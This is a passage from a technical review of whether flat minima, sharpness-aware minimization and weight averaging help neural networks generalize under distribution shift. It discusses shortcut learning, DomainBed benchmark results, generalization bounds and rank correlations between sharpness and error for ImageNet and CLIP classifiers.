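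In this model λmax equals the trace, because the two training examples have the same output gradient apart from its sign. Gradient descent with a step size above 1/3 therefore cannot settle at a solution that uses only x₂, but a solution that uses only x₁ can be stable up to a step size of 1. Large steps thus favour x₁, unlike weight decay, which favours x₂.

Suppose that x₂ changes sign after the shift while the label still follows x₁. The flattest solution is then right on every example and the smallest-norm solution is wrong on every example. If x₁ changes sign instead and the label follows x₂, the results are reversed. The training data and the trained weights are identical in the two cases, so nobody could tell from the trace or the norm which solution will be right after the shift. The choice of units also matters, because measuring x₂ in units nine times as large would make it x₁/3,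 and the flattest solution would then use x₂ and the smallest-norm solution x₁.

Adaptive sharpness does not depend on units, but it favours yet another solution. If each curvature is multiplied by the square of its weight, the trace is 2 for either feature alone and 1 for the solution that uses both equally. That solution is a reasonable hedge if one feature disappears, because the output then has the right sign and half the usual size. If one feature changes sign, the two contributions cancel and the output is zero.

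### Sharpness measures as norms of the predictor

A diagonal linear network gives each input its own pair of weights, and theorists often use it as the simplest stand-in for a neural network. Andriushchenko and colleagues used one to examine why adaptive sharpness does not reliably predict generalisation. They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have the same scale, and scaled the weight changes to cancel the effect of rescaling the weights. Average-case adaptive sharpness is then the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients (the L1 norm), and worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest absolute value (the L∞ norm).

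These norms can rank two predictors in opposite orders. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have an L1 norm of 1 and an L∞ norm of 1, while (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) has norms of 1.6 and 0.4. The first predictor is therefore flatter by the average-case measure and the second by the worst-case measure. A low L1 norm is a good sign if the true relationship depends on only a few inputs. If it depends on many inputs about equally, a low L∞ norm is a better sign. The more common scaling, by the size of each weight, gives the sum of squared coefficients in the average case, which has a different meaning from either norm.

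The derivation assumes whitened inputs, for which only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, so it is only a guide to problems with many exact fits. The two-feature model also breaks this assumption, since its inputs are perfectly correlated and differ in scale. But the L1 result held up well when Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 diagonal networks on a problem with 200 inputs, 90% of which had no effect on the label. Average-case adaptive sharpness closely matched the L1 norm, and its rank correlation with test loss was about 0.8. The ordinary trace did worse, and the average-case and worst-case measures could move in opposite directions.

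The successful measure worked because the true relationship was sparse. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that no sharpness measure correlates with better generalisation for every data distribution. Their test data came from the training distribution, so choosing a measure required knowing only the true relationship in that distribution. Under distribution shift, it would also require knowing which parts of that relationship persist.

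### The features that trained networks prefer

Scimeca and colleagues built training sets in which several features determined the label equally well. In one, these features were the colour, shape, size and orientation of a simple drawn object. They then tested the networks on images where the features indicated different labels, to see which feature each network used. A fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer all relied much more on colour than on the other features. On a set of face photographs, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, but these differences were smaller.

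To compare the loss surfaces, the researchers also needed networks that relied on the features that networks used less often. They trained these on images in which only the chosen feature predicted the label, then computed the loss on the original training set, where every feature predicted the label. The surface was flatter and wider around the colour-based solutions than around the orientation-based ones. If colour stops predicting the label after a shift in the data, the colour-based solutions will predict badly despite being flatter.

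The evidence on flatness is rough because it comes from plots of the loss along two random directions. Another experiment measured how far the weights could move from a solution before further training led to a different feature. Networks that started far from a colour-based solution still returned to colour, while those that started some way from the other solutions tended to switch to colour. This experiment measures how strongly training is drawn to a solution, which need not match how flat the solution is.

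Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to simplicity. The smallest ResNet that could learn the colour labels had about 1,200 weights, compared with 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This fits the old description-length argument that simple solutions need less precise weights. But a feature that is simple to compute may not keep predicting the label beyond the training data's range.

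The features' scale also affects which one a network relies on. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. One way to make a feature more available is to multiply it by a constant, as the two-feature model does with x₂. In their synthetic data, the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. When they amplified the shortcut 64 times relative to the core feature, networks with nonlinear hidden units relied on it far more than the best possible classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, and it increased with network depth.

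They found a similar effect in images containing a circle and a square, where each object's colour carried one feature. A ResNet-18 favoured the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable guide. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the animals in front of them, which may partly explain why networks learn to recognise ducks by water. In the two-feature model, this preference for large features matches the solution with the smallest norm, not the flattest one. The flatter solution can therefore use either the preferred feature, as in the experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, or the neglected one.

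### How SAM balances strong and weak features

If ordinary training learns one feature and neglects another, a method that learns both could help when the data distribution shifts. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM helps in this way, for reasons that have little to do with flat minima.

They used four datasets, each with two correlated features. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour, which is correlated with gender. Waterbirds contains images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the bird. The other two datasets join a handwritten digit to a second image, so that either half gives the label. The second image is a photograph of a car or plane in CIFAR-MNIST and a picture of clothing in FMNIST-MNIST.

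After training each network with SGD or SAM, Springer and colleagues kept its internal representation and trained a new final layer to predict one feature at a time. For this they used a small balanced dataset in which the two features were unrelated. The new layer's error indicates how well the network had represented that feature. They called the feature with the lower error under SGD "easy" and the other "hard". The table gives mean errors over four runs.

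| Dataset | Easy feature | SGD | SAM | Hard feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | 10.9% | 8.7% | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Bird type | 11.7% | 7.8% | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit | 0.1% | 0.1% | Car or plane | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Digit | 5.8% | 0.3% | Clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM did as well or better in every comparison. The gains for the Waterbirds background and for clothing are about as large as the variation between runs, so those two gains are uncertain. SAM also reduced ordinary test error, from 4.7% to 4.3% on CelebA and from 5.2% to 4.6% on Waterbirds.

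On CelebA and Waterbirds, the hard feature is the spurious one, and SAM improved the representation of both features. SAM leaves more information in the representation, which someone with balanced data can use to train a better final layer, but it evidently does not steer these networks away from shortcuts. The errors in the table do not measure how much the original classifier relied on the shortcut, or how well it would have performed after a shift without retraining.

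The same limitation applies to their tests on DomainBed, a benchmark of image collections in different styles or from different sources. They trained on all but one source, then fitted a new final layer to images from the remaining one. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, SAM raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points.

### Why Springer and colleagues credit the training dynamics

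To find the cause, Springer and colleagues built a small classification problem with two redundant features. One was a pair of line segments, which a linear classifier can separate, and the other was a pair of interleaved spirals. Their network processed the features separately, so they could measure how well it had learned each. They also simplified SAM so that its uphill step changed only the final layer. SGD and the simplified SAM both classified the data perfectly, but SGD learned the spiral poorly and the simplified SAM learned it well.

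For one example with label y, the network's score is f = v₁Φ₁ + v₂Φ₂, where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the outputs for the easy and hard features and v₁ and v₂ are their final weights. With logistic loss, the gradient for the rest of the network is, apart from its sign, the product of

σ(−yf) and v₁∇Φ₁ + v₂∇Φ₂,

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The factor σ(−yf) is the weight that the example receives. It is close to zero once the network classifies the example confidently, even if only the easy feature is responsible. The weights v₁ and v₂ determine how fast each feature is learned.

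Suppose y = 1, Φ₁ = 4, Φ₂ = 1 and both final weights are 1. The score is 5, so the example's weight is 0.0067. SAM's uphill step lowers each final weight in proportion to its feature's output. With a radius of 0.5, v₁ falls to 0.51 and v₂ to 0.88. The score drops to 2.9, and the example's weight rises to 0.050, about 7.5 times its former value. The hard feature's step also becomes 71% larger relative to the easy one's. SAM therefore keeps learning from examples that would barely affect SGD's updates, and shifts more of that learning to the hard feature.

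Springer and colleagues tested the two effects by building each into SGD separately. Each alone improved the spiral feature by a similar amount, and together they matched the simplified SAM. This is good evidence that the effects cause the improvement in the small problem, because the modified SGD does not search for flat minima. On CelebA and Waterbirds, SAM also spread the weights more evenly across examples, but the researchers could not isolate the effect on learning rates because the networks did not keep the features separate. The experiments do not rule out that flatness also contributes on those datasets.

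Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) support this account in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*. They prove that, early in the training of a two-layer convolutional network, the gap between how well the network has learned a fast feature and a slow one is always smaller under SAM than under gradient descent. They also show that strengthening the slow feature in the data by the right factor gives a plain gradient step the same balance between the two features as a SAM step. They focus mainly on accuracy within the data range, and find that learning features more evenly improves it too.

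The effect can depend on when training stops. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analysed a diagonal linear network trained with logistic loss on a single example with inputs (1, 2), which is close to the two-feature model. Gradient descent comes to rely on the larger input. Under SAM, in the limit of small steps, the coefficient of an input of size μ grows at a relative rate of

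2μ(1 − ρμ/n),

where ρ is SAM's radius and n is proportional to the length of the weight vector after each weight is multiplied by the size of its input. When n is small, the term in brackets holds back the larger input more than the smaller one. If ρ = 1 and all four weights start at 0.8, n is 2.53, and the rates are 1.21 for the smaller input and 0.84 for the larger. If the weights start at 1.5, the rates are 1.58 and 2.31, so the larger input leads from the beginning.

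In the first case n eventually grows, and the larger input overtakes the smaller one. If the loss goes to zero and the ratio of the coefficients settles, SAM ends up relying on the larger input, as gradient descent does. If the weights start below about 0.32, SAM shrinks both coefficients to zero and never fits the example. The temporary preference for the weak feature comes from dividing by the length of the gradient in SAM's uphill step, so we can't use it to infer which final solution is flatter. Weak features are also not always useful. On handwritten digits, a network trained with SAM put relatively more emphasis on faint background pixels than one trained with gradient descent.

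### What SGD learns first

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) derived SGD's preference for a shortcut without using any measure of flatness. They returned to the parity task, in which the label depends on whether two of the d input numbers agree, and added a shortcut by making a third number equal to the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and SGD draws fresh examples at every step, so the network cannot memorise a fixed training set.

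They proved that if exceptions are rare enough, with λ much smaller than 1/log d, the network follows the shortcut. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on the exceptions. This holds even after roughly enough training steps to learn the parity rule if there were no shortcut.

The network ends up relying on the shortcut because the gradient towards it is stronger at the start of training. The third number is correlated with the label by itself, so even a network with very small random weights receives a clear gradient towards using it. Neither of the first two numbers is correlated with the label by itself, so a unit can begin to learn their combination only from the small weights it happens to have on them, and this initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about √d. Both features then grow at similar relative rates, but the shortcut is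 already far ahead.

Once the shortcut classifies most examples confidently, their gradients shrink and the parity feature grows more slowly. According to Springer and colleagues, SAM partly reverses this loss of gradient. The exceptions still have a high loss, but there are too few of them to change the outcome in the time the theorem covers.

With more exceptions, the result can be different. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, some units learned the parity rule later in training, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other units kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but in a simplified model of a single unit the parity feature grows at a rate of

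2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

once the shortcut has stopped growing. The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. It falls to zero as the exceptions disappear, which is the situation in the two-feature model, where the training data contain no example on which the features disagree.

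## Image classifiers tested on unseen visual domains

In the two-feature model, the training data could not distinguish the right solution from the wrong one, but real training sets can be more informative. A classifier that has to recognise dogs in photographs, cartoons and paintings gains little from a shortcut that works in only one of these styles, so the features it learns are more likely to work on sketches too. Several groups have tested whether flat minima make this more likely still.

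Most of these tests use the DomainBed benchmark, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021. Each of its image collections has several domains, such as styles or places. PACS, for example, contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles. Researchers might train a classifier on photographs, cartoons and paintings, then test it on sketches. They repeat this, holding out each style in turn, and average the four accuracies.

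*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) used the five collections below. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the domains in each collection differ.

| Collection | Images | Classes | Domains | Difference between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | 4 | Style |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | 4 | Source of the photographs |
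| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | 4 | Style |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | 4 | Location of the camera |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | 6 | Style |

Researchers set aside 20% of the images from the training domains and use them to choose settings such as the learning rate. They are not allowed to use the held-out domain for this, because in practice they would have no labelled images from it. Under these rules, standard training did about as well as many methods designed for new domains, and better than some.

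The held-out domain is not always entirely new to the network, because researchers normally start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. When photographs are the held-out style in PACS, for example, the network has already trained on more than a million other photographs. Yu and colleagues list leakage of test information through pretraining as an open problem.

### Averaging the weights of one training run

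With a constant learning rate, SGD keeps moving the weights around a region of low loss without settling at its centre. Weight averaging uses the mean of several points on this path as the final model. Suppose the loss is ½(a² + b²) and training keeps visiting the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The loss is 0.5 at each point but zero at their mean. Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA) in 2018. It averages weights saved every few epochs late in training.

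Cha and colleagues saw two problems with using SWA on DomainBed. SWA usually averages fewer than ten sets of weights, which is very few for locating the centre of a region in a ResNet-50's 23-million-dimensional weight space. Networks also overfit small datasets such as PACS within a few epochs, so weights from late in training may be poor ones to average.

Stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD) averages the weights from every training step within a period chosen using the validation loss. Averaging starts at the first check whose loss is no higher than at either of the next two checks. It stops at the first of six consecutive checks at which the loss is more than 30% above its starting value, or 20% for the VLCS dataset. For example, if successive checks give losses of 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.26, averaging starts at the third check. With the 30% threshold, it stops at the first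 of six consecutive checks with losses above 0.325.

The table gives accuracy on held-out domains, with the mean over the five collections in the last column.

| Training method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, earlier published figures | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| Standard, rerun | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
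| SAM | 85.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 64.5% |
| SWA | 86.9% | 76.6% | 69.3% | 49.2% | 45.9% | 65.6% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| SWAD with SAM | 87.1% | 78.5% | 69.9% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 65.5% |

SWAD beats standard training by 3.6 points on the earlier figures for standard training and by 2.7 points on the rerun. SAM's lead shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.3 with the same change. The rerun is the fairer baseline because Cha and colleagues trained three times as long on DomainNet as the earlier researchers had, and this alone raised accuracy there by 3.1 points. SAM beat the rerun on four datasets but was 4.5 points worse on TerraIncognita.

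Much of SWAD's advantage over SWA depends on when it starts and stops averaging weights. Across PACS and VLCS, mean accuracy was 81.6% with SWA and 83.0% with SWAD. Averaging the weights from every step over a fixed period gave only 81.7%, while using SWAD's start and stop rules with weights from every hundredth step gave 82.2%. These rules exclude weights from before the network has learned the task and after it has overfitted, which could improve accuracy even if it doesn't lead to a flatter minimum.

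SWAD also helped on ImageNet, which has no separate training domains. It raised a ResNet-50's ordinary test accuracy from 76.5% to 77.0%, and its accuracy on paintings, sketches, toys and other renditions of the same objects from 36.7% to 38.8%.

### A bound with separate terms for flatness and shift

Cha and colleagues justified the search for flat minima with an upper bound on the error in an unseen domain. It applies to losses between 0 and 1 and assumes that the correct label for an image is the same in every domain. With high probability,

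target error ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ γ of L(w + δ) + ½Div + C.

The first term is the highest training loss within a distance γ of the weights, which SAM is designed to lower. C is a complexity term that depends on the number of weights and training images. Div is the divergence between the training and target domains. Half of Div is the largest difference between the probabilities that a training domain and the target domain give to the same set of images, averaged over the training domains.

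The proof combines two bounds. Replacing the training distribution with the target distribution can raise the average loss by at most ½Div, because the loss lies between 0 and 1. The average loss on the training distribution is at most the worst nearby training loss plus C.

Flatness affects only the first term of the bound, the worst nearby loss, while the shift affects only ½Div. If the worst nearby loss is 0.05 at a flat minimum and 0.30 at a sharp one, the flat minimum's bound is 0.25 lower, whether ½Div is 0 or 0.6. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that flatness protects a network against the shift itself. Because these bounds are only upper limits, the sharp network could still have the lower error in the target domain.

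If the training and target domains share no inputs, some set contains every training image and no target image, so ½Div is 1 and the bound is at least 1. The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information. Training on photographs and testing on sketches comes close to this case, because a photograph and a sketch almost never have identical pixels.

The complexity term C is another reason the theorem does not explain SWAD's accuracy, even without any shift. Cha and colleagues derive C by covering the space of weights with N small balls, where N grows exponentially with the number of weights. C includes √(ln N / m), where m is the number of training images. With 23 million weights, 10,000 images and a weight space only 2γ across, this part comes to about 40.

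### Flatter models that predict no better

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, made the objection about separate terms and added experimental evidence. They trained classifiers on three OfficeHome domains (clip art, product images and photographs) and tested them on the fourth, art. They compared standard training, SAM and a moving average of the weights over almost the whole of one run. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, computed on both the training and the test domains.

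SAM reached minima about as flat as those of the moving average but was less accurate on art. Combining the two methods gave flatter minima than either alone but was no more accurate than the moving average.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks showed the same pattern. A single network was 62.9% accurate with standard training and 63.5% with SAM, a difference well within the variation between runs. Averaging 20 networks raised accuracy to 67.3% with standard training and 66.7% with SAM, so SAM added nothing to the benefit of averaging in this test.

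These flatness measurements cover one held-out domain in one collection, and rescaling the weights can change the trace. The accuracy figures for SWAD give broader support, since adding SAM lowered its mean accuracy over the five collections from 66.9% to 65.5%. But two-thirds of that drop came from TerraIncognita, where SAM also does badly without averaging. On the other four collections, the drop averaged 0.6 points. There is therefore stronger evidence that adding SAM to averaging doesn't help than that it generally does harm.

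### Averaging as an ensemble

Ramé and colleagues explain the success of weight averaging by its similarity to an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. If the networks' weights are close together, each network's prediction varies approximately linearly with the difference between its weights and the mean weights. These differences average to zero, so the ensemble predicts almost the same as a single network with the mean weights.

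The approximation fails if the weights are too far apart. In the two-weight network, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give the correct output of 1, but their mean, (1.25, 1.25), gives 1.56. For the closer pair (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1), the mean gives about 1.01.

For squared error, the expected test error of an average of M networks is approximately

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance.

The bias is the error of the average prediction over all the networks that training might produce. The variance measures how far individual networks depart from that average, and the covariance measures how much they depart from it together. If the variance is 1, the covariance 0.2 and M is 20, the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.24, compared with 1 for a single network. If all the networks make the same predictions, the covariance is also 1 and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

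This explanation applies most directly when the inputs change but their correct labels do not, which Ramé and colleagues call diversity shift. The further a test image is from the training images, the less the training data constrain the prediction, so networks disagree more and averaging them removes more error. Ramé and colleagues derive this link between variance and distance for very wide networks, assuming that the training images have little in common with one another. They cite work showing that diversity shift dominates in the DomainBed collections.

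SAM's results fit this account. The errors of networks saved at different points in a SAM run were more alike than those from an ordinary run, so averaging the networks removed less variance. Cha and colleagues had already suggested that SAM restricts the variety of weights available for averaging.

In the runs by Ramé and colleagues, standard training reached an average accuracy of 64.6% across the five collections. Averaging the weights of 20 networks raised this to 66.8%, and averaging the predictions of 20 networks, a true ensemble, raised it to 67.1%. The ensemble's members were ordinary networks trained without any search for flat minima, so most of the benefit of averaging is available without a flatter minimum. Flatness may still contribute to weight averaging, which was slightly but consistently better than the ensemble in their detailed tests on art.

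Their own method, Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), increases the variety by averaging networks from separate runs with different settings. The runs must start from the same pretrained weights and use fairly similar settings, or the averaged network may perform worse than the individual networks. With 60 runs, DiWA reached 67.1%, compared with SWAD's 66.9%. It reached 68.0% when every run also began with the same trained final layer.

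Averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the networks share. In correlation shift, the correct label for a given input changes between training and testing. In ColoredMNIST, for example, a digit's colour predicts its label in training, but the link is reversed in the test. Networks that have all learned to use colour make the same mistakes, and Ramé and colleagues report that weight averaging fails there. Likewise, averaging 20 solutions of the two-feature model that rely on x₂ gives another solution that relies on x₂.

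Networks can also share mistakes in regions that the training data do not cover. If every network continues a curve as a straight line where the true relationship bends, their average is a straight line too. In the decomposition, this error is part of the bias, which averaging does not change. Weight averaging therefore helps with only some of the errors beyond the training range, those caused by unstable predictions.

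### A bound that connects sharpness to shift

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, tried to supply the missing connection between flatness and shift. They divide the space of examples into K regions and let ε be the largest difference between the loss on a training example and the loss on any other example in its region. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound is

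target loss ≤ training loss + D + 2ε + 3√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/p)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples and p is the probability that the bound fails. D compares the share of training examples in each region with the share of target examples there and adds up the differences.

If a shift moves every input a little but leaves each one in its region, D is zero and the shift can add at most 2ε. Zou and colleagues show that ε is small when the minimum is flat, as measured by relative flatness, so on their account flatness limits the harm from a small shift.

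However, the result linking ε to sharpness covers only networks with random, fixed hidden weights and a trained output layer, and it requires smoothness conditions within each region. If the target examples fall in regions that contain no training examples, D is 2, twice the largest possible loss, so the bound is as uninformative as SWAD's. The bound's last term is below 1 only if there are at least 12 times as many training examples as regions. In one of the paper's experiments, with 1,000 regions and 500 examples, that term is about 5.

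A regression experiment in the same work supports the theory less than it seems to. The researchers trained on data generated with one set of coefficients and tested on data generated with those coefficients rotated by an angle α. A stronger penalty on coefficient size gave lower sharpness and a smaller rise in test loss. But shrinking the predictions reduces that rise by itself. If the true coefficients have length 1 and the fitted ones are c times as long, the squared error after rotation is 1 + c² − 2c cos α. Without rotation, the error is 0 for c = 1 and 0.25 for c = 0.5. At 180°, it is 4 for c = 1 and 2.25 for c = 0.5, so the smaller coefficients do better, but only because the relationship has reversed.

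### Rotations between and beyond the training angles

Zou and colleagues also tested image classifiers on handwritten digits rotated by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75°. They trained small fully connected networks on five of the angles and tested them on the sixth, using standard training, SWAD and two other methods, with six runs of each. Networks at flatter minima tended to be more accurate at the held-out angle.

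The combined plot covers held-out angles from 15° to 60°, each between two training angles. A network tested at 30°, for example, has learned from the same kinds of digit at 15° and 45°. The test domains are therefore new but still within the training range. The researchers also rescaled the sharpness values to make different training methods comparable, so the plot is weaker evidence about differences between methods than about differences between runs of one method.

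Schapiro and Zhao ran a harder test in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained only on upright digits and tested on digits rotated by 60°. They also used digits with all pixel values raised by 1, forest data sorted by distance from water, and school portraits sorted by date. The table compares Adam, the original SAM and the best of eight SAM versions on each test.

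| Change from training to test | Adam | SAM | Best version of SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 60° | 25.3% | 26.1% | 27.2% |
| Digits with raised pixel values | 85.0% | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| Forest sites further from water | 69.8% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Later school portraits | 86.4% | 87.8% | 90.8% |

Schapiro and Zhao report that SAM beat Adam by 4.76% on average and that the best versions beat it by 8.01%. These are relative improvements, equal to about 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points. The 8.01% figure is optimistic because it uses the version with the highest test accuracy in each row. SAM used a learning rate ten times the Adam baseline's, so some of the difference may be unrelated to sharpness.

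About two-thirds of SAM's total gain came from the digits with raised pixel values. On the rotated digits, the clearest case of extrapolation, SAM's advantage was smaller than the variation between runs, and both methods misclassified about three-quarters of them.

Adding data from between the training and test domains improved accuracy much more than SAM did. In a second experiment, the network also received unlabelled digits at 50 intermediate stages of rotation. It labelled the images at each stage and trained on those labels before moving to the next. Accuracy at 60° rose by almost 70 points, to 93.8% with Adam and 94.5% with SAM.

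The theory in this work has the same limitation as SWAD's. The bound for a single shift adds sharpness to a separate measure of the distance between domains. The authors acknowledge that their bound for a gradual shift is asymptotically no better than an earlier one that does not use sharpness.

### Sharpness within each domain

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DGSAM*, argue that when there are several training domains, SAM lowers the sharpness of their average loss, but this average can be flat while the loss in each domain is steep. Suppose that near the current weights one domain's loss is 1 + 5w and another's is 1 − 5w. Their average is 1 for every w, but a change of 0.1 in w can raise either domain's loss by 0.5. A new domain that resembles only one of them might be just as sensitive to changes in w.

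DGSAM takes a step that increases the loss on each training domain in turn, starting each step where the last one ended. It collects the gradients along the way and uses them to update the original weights. With three training domains, each update takes four domain gradients, compared with six for SAM.

DGSAM averaged 67.2% on the five DomainBed collections, 2.7 points above SAM and slightly above SWAD. Nearly half of its lead over SAM came from TerraIncognita, where DGSAM scored 49.9% and SAM scored 43.3%. Adding SWAD's averaging to DGSAM raised the mean to 67.8%, so at least one method that seeks flat minima combines well with averaging, although SAM does not.

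On DomainNet, the worst-case rise in loss within each domain averaged 4.79 for SAM and 2.98 for DGSAM over five training domains. On the unseen domain, it was 70.59 for SAM and 42.46 for DGSAM. DGSAM's accuracy on DomainNet was 45.5%, compared with 44.3% for SAM. These results fit the idea that flatness within each domain matters, but they cover only two methods. The trained weights are also unlikely to be at a minimum of the unseen domain's loss, so the rise in loss measured there partly reflects the slope.

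### Whether accuracy follows measured flatness

Cha and colleagues measured flatness on PACS by moving the weights a fixed distance in 100 random directions and averaging the rise in loss. SWAD's solutions were the flattest in every case, on both the training and the unseen domains. SAM and SWA gave flatter solutions than standard training on average, and SWA's were flatter than SAM's. Accuracy on PACS was 87.1% for SWAD, 85.9% for SWA, 85.5% for SAM and 85.3% for standard training, which is the order one would expect if flatness improved accuracy, although only SWAD was clearly ahead and the other three were within 0.6 points of each other.

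| Study | Test | Measure of sharpness | Were flatter models more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | PACS | Average rise in loss | Yes, across four methods |
| Ramé and colleagues | Art in OfficeHome | Trace of the Hessian | Not consistently |
| Zou and colleagues | Rotated digits | Relative flatness | Yes, between training angles |
| Song and colleagues | DomainNet | Worst-case rise in each domain | Yes, across two methods |

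The first two results conflict on whether SAM's minima are sharper than those found by averaging. The choice of measure should not matter much, because the average rise in loss is roughly proportional to the trace for small changes to the weights. But the studies used different image collections and averaging methods, and the first also measured larger changes to the weights. Computing one measure for every method on all five collections would show which of these differences explains the conflict.

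Cha and colleagues expected flat minima to have a larger advantage under distribution shift than within the data range, because the loss surfaces differ more under shift. They tested this on PACS by measuring error on held-out images from the training domains as well as on unseen domains. As they expected, SWAD cut the error more on unseen domains (1.8 percentage points) than on the held-out images (1.1 points). SAM did the opposite, cutting it by 0.2 points on unseen domains and 0.8 points on the held-out images. In proportion to the original error, both methods helped less on unseen domains. SWAD removed about a third of the errors within the training domains and an eighth of those outside them, while SAM removed about a quarter of the errors within them and a seventieth of those outside.

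## Vision and language classifiers compared by sharpness under distribution shift

Most of the tests on unseen domains compared only a few training methods, so one or two methods that happened to produce flat, accurate classifiers could account for the whole pattern. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead tested several hundred trained classifiers to see whether the flatter ones made fewer errors, both on ordinary test data and under distribution shift. In several groups of models, the flatter classifiers made more errors under shift.

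### How the study measured sharpness

The researchers measured adaptive sharpness so that rescaling the weights would not distort the comparison. They focused on the worst-case version, limiting each weight to a relative change of at most ρ and averaging the result over groups of 256 training examples. They also computed an average-case version.

Like relative flatness, adaptive sharpness still depends on the classifier's confidence. The researchers therefore added a normalised version of each measure, which first divides each example's output scores by their standard deviation.

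Each comparison covers only models with the same architecture and training set, because changing either changes the loss surface. The statistic reported for each group is Kendall's τ between sharpness and test error. A positive τ means flatter models tend to make fewer errors. If sharpness and error were unrelated, τ for a group of 50 to 70 models would fall within about 0.2 of zero 95% of the time.

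### Three groups of ImageNet classifiers

The first part of the study covers 56 vision transformers that Steiner and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet. They differ in data augmentation, weight decay, learning rate and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Their test errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%. A second group contains 54 transformers from the same source that were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset.

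The second part covers 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on a very large set of captioned images. One is the original model, and Wortsman and colleagues had fine-tuned the other 71 on ImageNet with randomly chosen learning rates, training lengths and other settings.

The shifted test sets consist of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, sketches, photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ObjectNet's images of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives τ for worst-case sharpness with ρ = 0.002.

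| Models | Scores | ImageNet | Renditions | Sketches | Hard photographs | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 trained from scratch | Raw | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| 56 trained from scratch | Normalised | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| 54 pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Raw | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| 54 pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Normalised | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.44 |
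| 72 CLIP models | Raw | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| 72 CLIP models | Normalised | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |

Among the 56 transformers trained from scratch, those that were flatter by the raw measure made more errors on every test set, but normalising the scores removed this correlation. In the companion group, normalising produced a negative correlation where there had been almost none. The normalised measure separated the 56 models into those trained with dropout and those trained without it, but the two clusters did not differ consistently in test error.

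The study's summary omits an exception, average-case sharpness with normalised scores. At all three radii tried, its correlation with error across the 56 models was between 0.42 and 0.46 on ImageNet and between 0.29 and 0.43 on the shifted sets. This moderately supports the flatness claim, although some of the flattest models still had high error under shift. But in the companion group, the correlations were between −0.06 and −0.25. A measure that works for one group of transformers may therefore fail for another with the same architecture and similar training settings.

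The CLIP models show the clearest reversal. On ordinary ImageNet images, sharpness and error are almost unrelated. On the hard photographs, τ was −0.58, so the flatter model made more errors in about 79% of pairs. Most other versions of the measure also correlated negatively with error under shift, but average-case sharpness with normalised scores correlated positively at the largest radius, with τ of 0.26 on renditions and 0.23 on the hard photographs.

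### How the learning rate can reverse the correlation

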